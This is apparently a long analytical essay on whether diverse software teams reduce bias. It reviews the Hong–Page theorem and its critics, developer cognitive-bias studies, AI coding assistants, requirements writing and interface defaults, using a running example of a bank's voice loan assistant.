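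- No solver ever ends on a worse solution than it started from, and running the same solver twice changes nothing.
- The problem is difficult: no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- The pool is diverse: for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool will move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.

Hong and Page proved that under these assumptions, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that a group of N₁ solvers drawn at random does better than the N₁ best solvers from a separate random draw of N. The same solver can appear many times in a draw.

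Suppose a product has three possible designs, worth 0, 50 and 100 points. Solver A can turn the worst design into the best but cannot improve the middle one. Solver B can improve only the middle design, which it also turns into the best. A averages 83 points and B averages 67, so A is the better solver. If ten solvers are drawn at random, with A and B equally likely, the group will include both 99.8 per cent of the time, and a group with both always reaches 100. If 100 solvers are drawn instead and the best ten are chosen, those ten will almost certainly all be copies of A. They will average 83, the same as a single A, because none of them can improve the middle design.

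Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which no two solvers were the same. They placed 2,000 points around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each of the 1,320 possible solvers had three different step lengths from 1 to 12, which it tried in a fixed order, moving whenever a step led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 as a group, and ten random solvers averaged 94.53. Individual ability hardly varied, though. In the one run the paper details, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so the random group gained variety with little loss of individual ability.

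### Objections and replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The error arises when two solutions have the same value. One solver can then move from the first to the second and another can move back, which satisfies the diversity assumption without improving anything. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the error.

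A more serious criticism is that the theorem is trivial. Even after the repair, its assumptions guarantee that no solver always succeeds alone, that the whole pool always succeeds together, and that a thousand copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. The random group wins because it is large enough to include the whole pool, including the best solver. In Thompson's illustration, someone draws 50 solvers at random from a pool of six and compares them with the 50 best of 10,000 draws from the same six. An employer could apply the theorem only by cloning applicants, and even then the clones could divide up the work, which the theorem's solvers cannot do.

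The theorem also assumes a single best solver. Ruling out ties between solutions does not guarantee one, although Hong and Page wrote that it does. For example, suppose four designs are worth 0, 20, 40 and 100. One solver improves only the third design, raising it to 100. Another raises the first two to 40 and stops there. Both average 55 across the four starting designs. Together they always reach 100, so no random group can beat a "best" group that contains both. The theorem therefore depends on the best performers being copies of one another, which it does not prove.

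Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its explanation. She reasoned that if variety caused the random group's success, a group with the most variety possible should do even better. In her tests, such groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she credited randomness instead.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found a flaw in that inference. Hong and Page's measure of variety compares step lengths position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. Variety does seem to improve results, provided it means covering more of the available methods. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive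 diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of the random groups had all 12 step lengths, so they were close to trying everything. A software team of ten people, however, cannot cover all the relevant human experience.

The original result holds under its own assumptions. When Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 circles with groups of nine, the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. But the values on each circle were random, so the "best" solvers on one circle were more lucky than able and had no advantage on the next. The researchers therefore smoothed the values so that neighbouring points had similar ones, just as similar designs in engineering often perform similarly. Skill then carried over from one problem to another, and past a modest degree of smoothness the groups of top performers won, although narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison).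 The random groups pulled ahead again when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths, while smaller group sizes favoured the top performers. Reijula and Kuorikoski found a similar trade-off with a different kind of structured problem. High-ability groups did better when groups were small and tasks were simple, and diverse groups did slightly better when groups were larger and tasks were complex.

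Few studies have tested the prediction with people as the solvers. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which it held when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but failed when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem.

Page has defended the theorem, comparing its certainty to that of Pythagoras's theorem in 2007 and replying to Thompson in 2015 with a condition that, as Grim and colleagues note, deals with the problem of ties. His better defence is the mechanism, which he admits "is not deep". The best solvers probably resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places. He also acknowledges that the theorem needs a large pool of candidates and a team with more than a handful of members. With only 15 candidates, he wrote, the best ten should beat a random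 ten because they are bound to differ from one another. A five-person software team hired from a dozen applicants meets neither condition.

### What the theorem implies for finding bias

Very little of the theorem applies to noticing bias. Its diversity assumption is that for every imperfect solution, someone in the pool can find a better one. With bias, the dispute is about whether anyone available would see the flaw at all. The theorem cannot be evidence that someone would, because it already assumes this.

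The theorem also assumes that the solvers agree about which solutions are better. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity?* describes this as a general weakness of such models, because people with the same evidence can still value an approach differently. At the bank, a manager who counts the hours loan officers save might prefer one design, while a tester who counts how many callers get cut off might prefer the other. The theorem also leaves out people keeping quiet, being overruled or talking colleagues out of good ideas.

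The theorem doesn't apply to some questions about bias. Suppose a team only has to decide whether the assistant is unfair to callers who stammer. The diversity assumption requires some solver to move from the wrong answer, and with only two answers, it must move to the right one. That solver never leaves the right answer, so it succeeds from every starting point. The difficulty assumption forbids such a solver, so the two assumptions contradict each other. The theorem fits the task of redesigning the assistant better, because there are many possible pauses, prompts and channels, but by then someone has already noticed the problem.

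Different meanings of diversity are also easy to confuse. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* classes Hong and Page's notion as egalitarian, and separates it from normic and representative notions. Roughly, egalitarian diversity is an even spread of differences, normic diversity is departure from a group treated as the norm, and representative diversity is resemblance to a wider population. The case for hiring people whom the software industry usually leaves out relies on normic or representative diversity, so it needs separate support.

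The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson offers a modest reading of Hong and Page's theorem that seems right. A relay coach should pick the fastest runners, and many people generalise from such cases to the rule that the best team consists of the best individuals. The theorem shows that this rule is not true by definition. In Hong and Page's model, a group gets stuck only where all its members do, and this idea applies directly to bias. A bank choosing a fifth engineer can use the idea without the theorem, by asking what each candidate would be likely to notice that the current four would miss.

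## Cognitive bias in developers' judgement

An engineer hired to notice what the rest of the team would miss will still share many of their habits of thought. Some cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, are so common that almost any recruit would have them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974. People rarely have time to weigh every option, so they rely on mental shortcuts, which usually work but can lead to these errors. Alebachew and Brown (2024) explain in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* that cognitive biases, unlike ordinary slips, occur predictably in particular circumstances.

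Prejudice is an unfavourable attitude towards a group of people. An engineer who keeps a four-second timeout because the first prototype had one may have nothing against people who stammer. But prejudice can also distort a developer's judgement. Alebachew and Brown describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which programmers reviewed proposed code changes. Reviewers were more likely to reject a change labelled as written by a woman or a computer program than the same change labelled as written by a man. Women, too, were harsher on code with a woman's name, and the reviewers said they had not considered gender. On this evidence, adding more women to the group would not have solved the problem.

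### Five biases in an AI project

Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first figure or idea people see. If the prototype of a bank's loan assistant waits four seconds for an answer, the team may argue about whether to make it five or six and never consider 15.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who thinks a speech recogniser works well may test it on clear recordings and blame the phone line when it mishears a caller.

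Fixation means sticking with an approach despite new evidence against it. A team might spend weeks adjusting the recogniser's settings to improve its results for rural callers, even though the training recordings contain hardly any rural speech. Fixation overlaps with anchoring, and researchers often group the two together.

People show availability bias when they judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. After one memorable complaint about traffic noise, the bank's testers may check noisy calls thoroughly and forget callers who speak slowly.

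False consensus is the tendency for people to see their own choices and habits as more common than people who choose differently think they are. An engineer who answers recorded questions instantly may assume that nearly everyone does. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises the classic evidence, a set of experiments that Lee Ross and colleagues ran in 1977 with 504 Stanford undergraduates. In one experiment, students said whether they would agree to wear a sandwich board, then estimated how many of their peers would agree. Students who said they would agree gave higher estimates than those who said they would refuse. Some difference is reasonable, because a person's own choice is weak evidence of what others would choose. But developers risk relying on that evidence when better information is available, such as a log of how long callers take to answer.

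### What the field studies counted

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani et al., 2017) reviewed 65 studies, none of which had observed developers at their ordinary work. For *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues therefore watched ten developers at a US software start-up for up to an hour each. The developers thought aloud, and the researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or editing code, and linked 953 of them (about 46 per cent) to at least one bias.

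Fixation, which in their scheme includes anchoring, was the most common category, with 477 actions. One developer tried five changes to a database query before he noticed that his programming environment had stopped working.

The developers later undid, redid or discarded about 80 per cent of the biased actions and about 30 per cent of the others. Biased actions made up about 70 per cent of all the reversed actions, which is the figure given in the study's abstract. The labelling may partly explain the link between bias and rework. All 76 actions labelled as blind trust in tools ended in rework, as did all 62 labelled as keeping defaults, so the researchers may have found it easier to recognise a bias when an action failed. The researchers note that a bias can sometimes save effort.

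In January 2026, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues published *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, a similar study of developers who use AI assistants. They observed seven students and seven professionals working on projects they had chosen. The researchers linked 983 of 2,013 actions (48.8 per cent) to a bias. They devised 15 categories of bias for this kind of work and saw 13 of them in the sessions.

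The paper's results section correctly reports that 56.4 per cent of AI-related actions were biased (456 of 808), compared with 43.7 per cent of the 1,205 actions without AI. The abstract wrongly gives 56.4 per cent as the share of biased actions that involved AI. That share was 46.4 per cent (456 of 983).

This difference doesn't prove that AI assistants make developers more biased. Developers may turn to an assistant when a task is difficult or they are in a hurry, and the statistical test treats the actions as independent although they came from only 14 people. Bias also barely predicted rework in these sessions, as developers reversed 29.8 per cent of biased AI-related actions and 29.5 per cent of all AI-related actions.

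Both studies count errors of judgement rather than unfair outcomes. One developer in the 2020 study spent six minutes looking for a file that did not exist, which wasted her time but harmed no group of users. An engineer who assumes, without saying so, that every caller speaks fluently might do far more harm without adding any actions to the count. The participants also worked alone, so the studies cannot show whether a colleague would have caught their errors, or what sort of colleague would have done so.

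### Which errors a mixed team can correct

Mixing backgrounds on a team can help reduce errors that depend on a person's own experience, such as treating one's own habits as the default. It does little to reduce anchoring, which affects people of every background.

Most of the five biases have a part that nearly everyone shares and a part that varies.

| Bias | What nearly everyone shares | What can differ between colleagues |
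|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The pull of the first figure | Very little once everyone has seen the same figure |
| Confirmation | A preference for evidence that fits one's beliefs | The belief; someone who expects the recogniser to fail will look for failures |
| Fixation | Reluctance to abandon an approach | How much work each person has put into it |
| Availability | Treating what is easy to recall as likely | Which examples come to mind |
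| False consensus | Using oneself as a guide to other people | One's own habits and needs |

A newcomer of any background may escape fixation simply because she hasn't spent three weeks on the failing approach.

Mixed teams show the most promise against false consensus, although diversity does not cure it. Suppose that four fluent engineers each guess that 1 per cent of callers need a longer pause, and a colleague who stammers guesses 10 per cent. She may be generalising from herself just as they are, and the true figure could be 4 per cent. But the disagreement gives the team a reason to check the call records, which it would have lacked if all five engineers had been fluent and guessed 1 per cent.

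### A survey of men and women in Finnish IT

Women are more likely than men to have used products that men designed with men in mind, but a 2024 survey of 93 IT professionals in Finland or at Finnish companies did not find that women do more about gender-related bias. Kronqvist and Rousi, in *Gender-based cognitive bias and design thinking*, found that men were more likely to report collecting information from diverse users (p = 0.018). Asked in an open question how to deal with cognitive bias, 22 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women mentioned acknowledging that it exists. Women were more familiar with design thinking, a method that combines user research with repeated testing of prototypes.

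Only 24 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men said that gender was relevant to their own design decisions, a difference well within chance. These results do not support the abstract's claim that women were also more likely to see gender-based bias as relevant.

The finding about user research is weak too. The survey did not ask about job roles, and Kronqvist and Rousi acknowledge that the women may have been more likely to hold jobs with no user contact. The answer options began with "we", so people may have been describing their employer's practice rather than their own. The paper also words the crucial option in two ways, once as collecting diverse user information and once as collecting data by several methods. The paper makes more than 25 comparisons, so one or two would probably fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

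The survey is evidence against the assumption that a manager can add a woman to a team and expect her to take on this work. But it doesn't show that men are better at countering bias, and it doesn't compare mixed teams with uniform ones. One man's answer suggests that a survey question can also expose an assumption. He wrote that he had never connected his gender with how he considered users' needs, and then noticed that he had been assuming those needs did not depend on gender.

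### When a varied team anchors on one prototype

Even a diverse team may misjudge how long the loan assistant should pause if its members have already seen the prototype's four-second pause. Suppose that callers who stammer need 12 seconds, and that five colleagues with very different backgrounds would independently guess 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Their errors cancel out, giving an average of 12. If they all see the prototype first, and it pulls each guess halfway towards four seconds, the guesses become 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with an average of 8. Averaging still removes their individual errors, but not the error they share. The guesses are also closer together, which may make the team more confident even though the average is less accurate.

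Experiments suggest that this can happen in real groups. De Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, found in three studies that cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. The anchor influenced each member's preferences early on, and the researchers found no evidence that it worked by distorting the information members exchanged. If the same holds for a software team, private votes taken after a demonstration would already be anchored, so the bank would have to ask each person for a figure before showing anyone the prototype.

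Who trusts whom in the group may also matter, though this is less clear. In *The effect of social network structure on group anchoring bias*, Palombi, Nonino and Borgatti (2024) showed students a high or low figure, then had them estimate quantities such as the price of a painting, either alone or in groups of four. They concluded that groups in which everyone trusted one central person anchored on the figure more than individuals did, but groups whose members trusted one another did not.

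Their own averages seem to show the opposite. They scored each estimate by its percentile among students who had seen no anchor, so an unaffected estimate would score about 50. After a low anchor, individuals averaged 28 and groups with mutual trust 27, but groups with one central person averaged about 40, so the anchor had affected them less. After a high anchor, all three averaged between 73 and 77. The index behind the conclusion appears to average the high and low scores together, which would not measure anchoring. The study does show that every kind of group gave higher estimates after a high anchor than after a low one.

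Judging separately also helps protect a team from the effects of speaking order. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show that the consensus a group reaches can depend on the order in which its members speak, even if they are fairly rational. If everyone writes down a figure before the discussion, the team at least has a record of what the later speakers thought before they heard the earlier ones.

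The team then has to combine the estimates. In the experiments in *Prescribing Agreement Improves Judgments and Decisions*, people first made their own decisions, then some had to reach agreement with a partner while others could revise their own answers. Those who only revised gave more weight to their own judgement, while those who had to agree weighed both judgements more equally and gave more accurate answers. Requiring agreement could help a colleague whose estimate is far from everyone else's, though the experiments did not involve software teams or questions of fairness.

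Another option is to hold groups accountable for how they reach a decision, which De Wilde and colleagues found reduced anchoring. A bank could require its team to explain how it chose the length of the pause. Training may help with confirmation bias. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested such training on most of the national risk analysts in one European country and found that it reduced the bias.

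None of these procedures removes a blind spot that the whole team shares. Members of a varied team can start from different views, and judging separately keeps those views from converging on the prototype or the first speaker's opinion.

### AI coding assistants

Developers now spend much of their time judging code that an AI assistant suggests, where they would once have written it themselves. In the sessions that Zhou and colleagues observed, the most common bias in AI-related work was preferring a quick result despite later drawbacks, which affected 156 of the 808 actions. The next most common, affecting 102, was trusting a suggestion because it came from an automated system. One developer who didn't want to write web-page code pasted in a complete solution from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant's answers until one ran without errors. Another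 developer dismissed a correct answer because an earlier one had been wrong.

A suggestion can also act as an anchor. If an assistant proposes a three-second pause and five colleagues review it, their varied backgrounds may make less difference than if each had started from scratch. The same could happen if they work separately but consult the same assistant. Zhou and colleagues observed individuals, so they didn't test this.

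The assistants also show cognitive biases. In *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025) gave six AI models pairs of software-engineering dilemmas. Both versions of a dilemma had the same facts and the same correct answer, which the researchers checked with a logic program, but one contained wording that nudged the reader towards the wrong option, such as a mention that it had worked well before. Across the eight biases tested, the share of cases in which the models changed their answers ranged from 5.9 per cent for anchoring to 35.3 per cent for hindsight bias. For five of the biases, the rate rose as the dilemmas became more complex.

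The rates depend heavily on which model wrote the dilemmas. Every model tested was swayed by anchors in more than 11 per cent of the dilemmas written by a DeepSeek model, but hardly ever in those written by two OpenAI models. The researchers chose small or inexpensive models to test, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) tried warnings to avoid bias, step-by-step reasoning and two similar techniques on the same six models, and none significantly reduced any individual bias. But having the model set out the relevant engineering practices before it answered cut the rate of changed answers by about 51 per cent on average.

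These dilemmas concerned engineering choices, not fairness to users. If the method also works for fairness, the bank's team could give its assistant an explicit rule, such as testing every timeout with callers who stammer. But a team of fluent speakers might not think of that rule.

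## Requirements bias and whose needs are written down

A rule such as testing every timeout with callers who stammer would help most if it were included in the written requirements for the bank's loan assistant, because designers, programmers and testers all work from them.

### How requirements take shape

Teams usually begin with elicitation, in which an analyst or product manager interviews the client and future users, watches people do the work that the software will take over, and reads complaints and regulations. The analyst then turns the notes into written requirements, mostly in ordinary language. Anyone can read them, but two readers may understand them differently. "The assistant must respond promptly" could mean within one second or five.

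Colleagues then inspect the document. They look for gaps, contradictions and ambiguous statements before anyone writes code, while mistakes are still cheap to correct.

Bias can enter this process in three ways. The simplest is that nobody asks a group what it needs. The bank's product manager might interview branch staff and a dozen borrowers, but no deaf people who make phone calls through a relay operator.

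An analyst can also ask the right person and record the answer wrongly. Suppose a fruit picker explains that she earns nearly all her money between June and October, and the analyst writes that some callers have low incomes. A programmer who reads this will plan for people who earn little, although the fruit picker may earn as much in a year as a shop assistant.

Finally, the bank can choose to solve a different problem from the one callers have. The bank wants fewer enquiries to reach its loan officers, but callers may care more about learning what would make them eligible. The document could describe completely and accurately how to reduce enquiries without helping the callers. Inspectors who check each statement against the stated purpose will not find this fault, because the fault is in the purpose itself.

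### Omissions and coding errors

Suppose the document does state that people using a relay service must be able to answer all six questions, but the assistant hangs up on them. The team has then implemented a stated requirement badly, and a tester of any background can discover this by comparing the product with the document.

If the requirement is missing, the caller has the same experience, but tests based on the document will not reveal the problem. Only someone who knows something the document leaves out can notice the omission, so varied backgrounds should help more with omissions than with coding errors. When a complaint arrives, the bank can check whether the requirement was written down. If it was, the team needs better coding or testing. If it was not, the team needs a source of information that it lacked.

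### Experiments with inspectors

The best experimental evidence that people's training affects what they notice in requirements comes from Microsoft. In *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008) had more than 70 professionals there inspect requirements, and compared the number of defects each person found with their education and work history. Inspectors with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than computer science graduates. A master's degree or doctorate made no significant difference, nor did previous industry experience. The only work experience that helped significantly was experience writing requirements.

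Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey, making some changes to the original materials and procedures. Inspectors whose degrees were in fields related to software engineering again did worse than the others. This time the inspector's company, experience and proficiency in English also affected the results. The second result, from another country, makes it less likely that the first came from a peculiarity of Microsoft's recruitment, although Carver worked on both experiments.

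Neither paper's abstract gives the size of the difference. A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would seldom produce, but it can still be small, so a manager cannot tell from the abstracts whether an outsider would find one extra defect or ten.

The reason for the difference is also uncertain. A computer scientist who has seen many similar systems may fill a gap in the document from habit, without noticing it, while a history graduate has to ask. Another possibility is that employers hire programmers without computing degrees only if they are unusually good at something else, such as careful reading. Researchers cannot assign degrees at random, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

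Both experiments measured individuals, and their results do not by themselves support using a mixed team. Taken literally, they support replacing computer scientists with other graduates. A mixed team helps if the two kinds of inspector find different defects. Suppose a document has 20 defects, and a computer scientist finds six and a linguist finds nine. If the linguist's nine include all six of the computer scientist's, the pair finds nine, the same as the linguist alone. If only two defects appear on both lists, the pair finds 13.

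The defects in these experiments were also general, and the inspectors were not looking for unfairness. Someone who spots a contradiction between two statements may still not notice that a document omits callers who use a relay service. The experiments make it more plausible that a person's discipline affects which omissions they notice, but a direct test would need documents that leave out particular groups of users.

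How an employer organises an inspection may also matter. In his dissertation, *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* (2003), Carver noted that results vary widely even among inspectors who use the same technique. Earlier data gave some indication that detailed instructions helped less experienced inspectors but led experienced ones to find fewer defects. If that is right, a long fairness checklist could help the bank's newest engineer but hinder a colleague who has inspected requirements for years.

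### Who chooses the problem

By the time colleagues inspect a document, someone has already decided what the software is for. Research on medical patents suggests how much that decision depends on who makes it. In *Who do we invent for?* (*Science*, 2021), Koning, Samila and Ferguson analysed more than 440,000 US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. All-female teams were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. For teams with a female majority, the figure was 18 per cent, according to *While women inventors focus more on women's health*, a news release from AAAS, the journal's publisher.

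These are relative figures. If 10 in every 100 patents from all-male teams focused on women's health, 13 or 14 in every 100 from all-female teams would.

An earlier version of the research, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), explains the measurements. The researchers inferred inventors' gender from their names, classifying a name only if it belonged to one gender at least 95 per cent of the time in their lists. They then ran the opening text of each patent through indexing software from the US National Library of Medicine, which labels medical texts by subject and marks those concerned with female or male organs, diseases and bodily processes. These labels do not measure whether the invention worked or benefited any patient.

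Koning estimates in The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent* that there would have been about 6,500 (12 per cent) more female-focused inventions if men and women had been equally represented among inventors. He adds that the pattern holds even within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder that affects both sexes. It therefore does not arise only because more women work on conditions such as endometriosis. Women and men in the same area may still differ in their employers or funding, so the patent records cannot prove that gender caused the difference.

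Men's inventions changed too. According to the 2019 paper, the female-focused share of patents rose from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 per cent after the 1970s, and slightly more than half of that increase came from patents with no women among the inventors.

The finding most relevant to software teams is about authority. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020), in *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, compared research areas and found that a rise of ten percentage points in the share of female inventors led to 1.2 percentage points more female-focused patents, but only when women led the teams. Areas with more women in supporting roles produced no more of these patents. A likely explanation, given in the 2019 paper, is that junior scientists join laboratories with an existing research agenda and rarely control their own topics.

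Most developers of AI systems have no more control over their task than those junior scientists, because a client or an executive sets it. At the bank, the task came from whoever decided that too many enquiries were reaching the loan officers. A different fifth engineer would probably not have changed that decision. The analogy is closer for a start-up whose founders choose the product and write the software.

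The researchers limit their argument to medicine, where physical differences between groups matter more than in many other fields. Speech recognition and face recognition also depend on people's bodies, so the finding may carry over to them better than to credit scoring. But a team led by women might be more likely to build an app about the menopause without being more likely to discover that its speech recogniser mishears older callers. The patent research supports the claim that leaders' backgrounds influence which needs a project serves, but offers little support for the broader claim that diverse teams find more faults in a given product.

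### What practitioners write down

In some projects, nobody writes down the fairness requirements. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners about AI projects in 23 countries. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, which made it less likely that only enthusiasts would volunteer. Ten of the 26 reported no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one said everything happened through internal meetings. Eleven stored requirements on shared platforms such as Jira, Confluence or Google Drive. If a colleague at the bank mentions relay callers in a meeting and nobody writes it down, a tester who was not there has no record of it.

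Some participants had only a vague idea of what a fairness requirement would be. One said it was the first time he had heard of fairness in this context. Another, describing a Covid-19 dataset, said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80 per cent. The bank's speech recogniser meets that standard despite its poor results for rural speakers.

When asked how a fairness concern becomes a requirement, ten participants described starting from the data. They looked for imbalances or sensitive attributes, then wrote a requirement to address what they found. Only two described having stakeholders or experts define what fairness should mean. Starting from the data can reveal that the bank's recordings include few rural speakers, but it is much less likely to reveal that a group, such as relay callers, is missing entirely.

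Consultation was more common during requirements collection, where ten participants mentioned it. However, they mostly consulted supervisors, clients, experts and fellow team members, who may know no more about relay calls than the engineers do. One participant gave the example of a requirement that a model "shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". This might protect people who live on minor roads, but it does not mention them, and a tester could check it without considering who they are.

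Boufaied and colleagues found similar gaps among junior and senior staff, in different jobs and on several continents. But with 26 participants across 23 countries, they could hardly have detected differences between countries. They also did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones, so the interviews show how requirements get lost but not whether a more diverse team would lose fewer.

### A template that names the user

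Requiring the writer to name a person makes omissions harder. *AI for All* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2023) adapted the user story, a one-sentence format that many programmers already use. The format is roughly "As a person in a certain role, I want a part of the system to do something, so that I get some benefit."

A story must meet two conditions to count as a diversity and inclusion requirement:

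- The role must include a protected attribute, such as ethnicity or disability, with a particular value, or else the behaviour must refer to such an attribute. "An Asian developer" meets this condition, and so does a request for audible feedback for people with a visual impairment. The group does not have to be a minority.
- The role, process or part of the system must be under the project owner's responsibility and control. A start-up cannot write a requirement for national education policy.

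For the loan assistant, a valid story would be: "As a caller who stammers, I want the assistant to wait while I finish a word, so that it does not hang up on me." A demand for better phone reception in villages would fail the second condition.

Bano and colleagues tried the template with four researchers who specialise in requirements, ethical AI, and diversity and inclusion. The three women and one man differed in age, race, language, nationality and religion. They received a list of 23 themes from the literature and wrote stories for two example products, a face-recognition system for office entry and a voice assistant for hospital staff. Their stories featured a woman wearing a niqab, a firefighter in heavy uniform, a health professional with a stammer and a parent whose two-year-old babbles in the background.

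The researchers then gave the same material to OpenAI's GPT-4. For the office system, GPT-4 mostly kept to familiar attributes such as race, gender, religion, age and disability, while the experts also considered occupations and habits. For the hospital assistant, GPT-4 included a worker with a hearing impairment who needed visual prompts. The experts' published sample for the assistant, which talks to its users, includes people with accents, a stammer, a soft voice and a visual impairment, but nobody who is hard of hearing. Even a varied group of inclusion specialists can apparently overlook users with hearing loss.

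The exercise cannot show that the template works, because no comparable group wrote requirements without it, and the experts might have thought of the same users anyway. They were also often imagining other people's needs, since Bano and colleagues do not report that any of the four experts was a firefighter or had a stammer.

Even when a story names the person making a request, the software team still has to decide whether to grant it. In one story, an employee wants the office system to allow for frequent smoking breaks. In another, a manager wants detailed reports of their team's movements during working hours. Several stories require the hospital assistant to recognise a voice "accurately" without stating how many errors would be acceptable, so a tester would not know when to fail the product.

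### Rewriting one requirement

Boufaied and colleagues quote a vague requirement from earlier research, under which a loan system must ensure that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Suppose the bank's document contains almost the same sentence: "The assistant must treat callers fairly regardless of their financial background."

Taken literally, this could stop the bank from considering income, which a lender has good reason to consider. The word "fairly" also has several technical meanings that can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 city callers would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 rural callers would. An assistant that offered appointments to exactly those people would satisfy equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of an appointment in both groups, but it would violate demographic parity, which requires that the same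 share of each group gets one. Specialists can confuse the terms too. Boufaied and colleagues treat "demographic parity" and "statistical parity" as one definition in their introduction, then later describe them as two definitions that a system is unlikely to satisfy together.

Before anyone writes code, the bank shows the sentence to a debt adviser, a customer who stammers and a tester.

| Reader | Comment | New requirement |
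|---|---|---|
| Debt adviser | Seasonal workers cannot name one monthly income, and some will give their worst month. Clients who hear that they are "unlikely to qualify" often give up and borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. | Callers can give their income for the past 12 months. Callers with a low score hear the main reason and can still ask for a loan officer. |
| Customer who stammers | His silences often come in the middle of a word, so a longer wait before he starts is not enough. He does not want to tell a machine that he stammers. | The assistant allows at least 15 seconds of silence before or during any answer, and does so for every caller. |
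| Tester | She cannot measure "fairly". The existing three-minute limit also conflicts with the longer silences. | The three-minute limit no longer applies. In a trial with 100 callers who stammer and 100 seasonal workers, at least 95 in each group answer all six questions. |

The tester found the conflict by calculating that three minutes for six questions leaves 30 seconds for each. If the recorded question takes 12 seconds and the caller is silent for 15, only three seconds remain for the answer.

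She asked for 100 callers in each group because a faulty assistant is less likely to pass a larger test by chance. If the assistant still cut off one in ten callers who stammer, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least 19 out of 20 got through and it passed. With 100 callers, the chance that at least 95 got through would be only 6 per cent.

The adviser and the customer supplied needs the tester might never have thought of, and she turned them into statements the team could check. One of the adviser's requests, to let low-scoring callers reach a loan officer, works against the bank's original aim of reducing enquiries, so the team cannot accept it without the manager who set that aim.

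The new version still fails deaf callers. The line can easily be silent for more than 15 seconds while a caller types a message to a relay operator, and the requirements then allow the assistant to hang up. The tester, working from the improved document, would mark the call as a pass. A deaf colleague, like the one who led another team to rethink its interaction design, would probably have noticed the problem.

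## Design bias in interfaces and defaults

Design bias can make a product unusable for some people even when its requirements are sound. Suppose the bank's document states that every caller must be able to answer all six questions, and the designer decides that callers will answer aloud. A man whose speech is slurred after a stroke may have no way to answer. If the assistant also accepted keypad answers, it would meet the same requirement and he could use it.

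Defaults can cause the same problem. Suppose the bank adds a web form to record each applicant's full name and household income. The designer makes both "first name" and "surname" compulsory, so the form rejects people with only one name, including many Indonesians. The income section has one box for the applicant and one for a spouse, so a woman who shares costs with her sister is unsure what to enter.

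An unclear explanation can also exclude people. The bank has to give low-scoring callers the main reason for their score, so the assistant tells them that "income variability exceeded the permitted range". A caller who isn't confident enough to ask a loan officer what this means may assume that she answered badly and give up.

### Telling design bias from requirements bias

A team can identify design bias by asking whether the written requirement could be met in another way that removes the harm. In all of these cases it could. The bank's original three-minute limit was requirements bias, because a relay caller cannot answer six questions in that time however the designer arranges them.

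The test is less reliable when the document leaves a group out. The bank's rewritten requirements tell the assistant to wait through at least 15 seconds of silence before hanging up. An assistant that waited two minutes would meet them and also serve relay callers, so the early hang-up counts as design bias under the test. But the document gave the designer no reason to choose two minutes. The bank should correct both the design and the document, or the next designer will probably repeat the mistake.

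### Discovering a default by using the product

People have little reason to notice a default that suits them, and specifications rarely mention it. Pandey and colleagues describe an example in a chapter of *Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion in Software Engineering* (edited by Damian, Blincoe and colleagues, 2024). Sighted programmers often build a form by dragging boxes and buttons into place with a mouse. The form looks right, but a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud to blind users, may reach the "submit" button before the first name. A specification that lists the boxes and button would not reveal the problem. A blind programmer runs into it while debugging the form, without planning an accessibility test.

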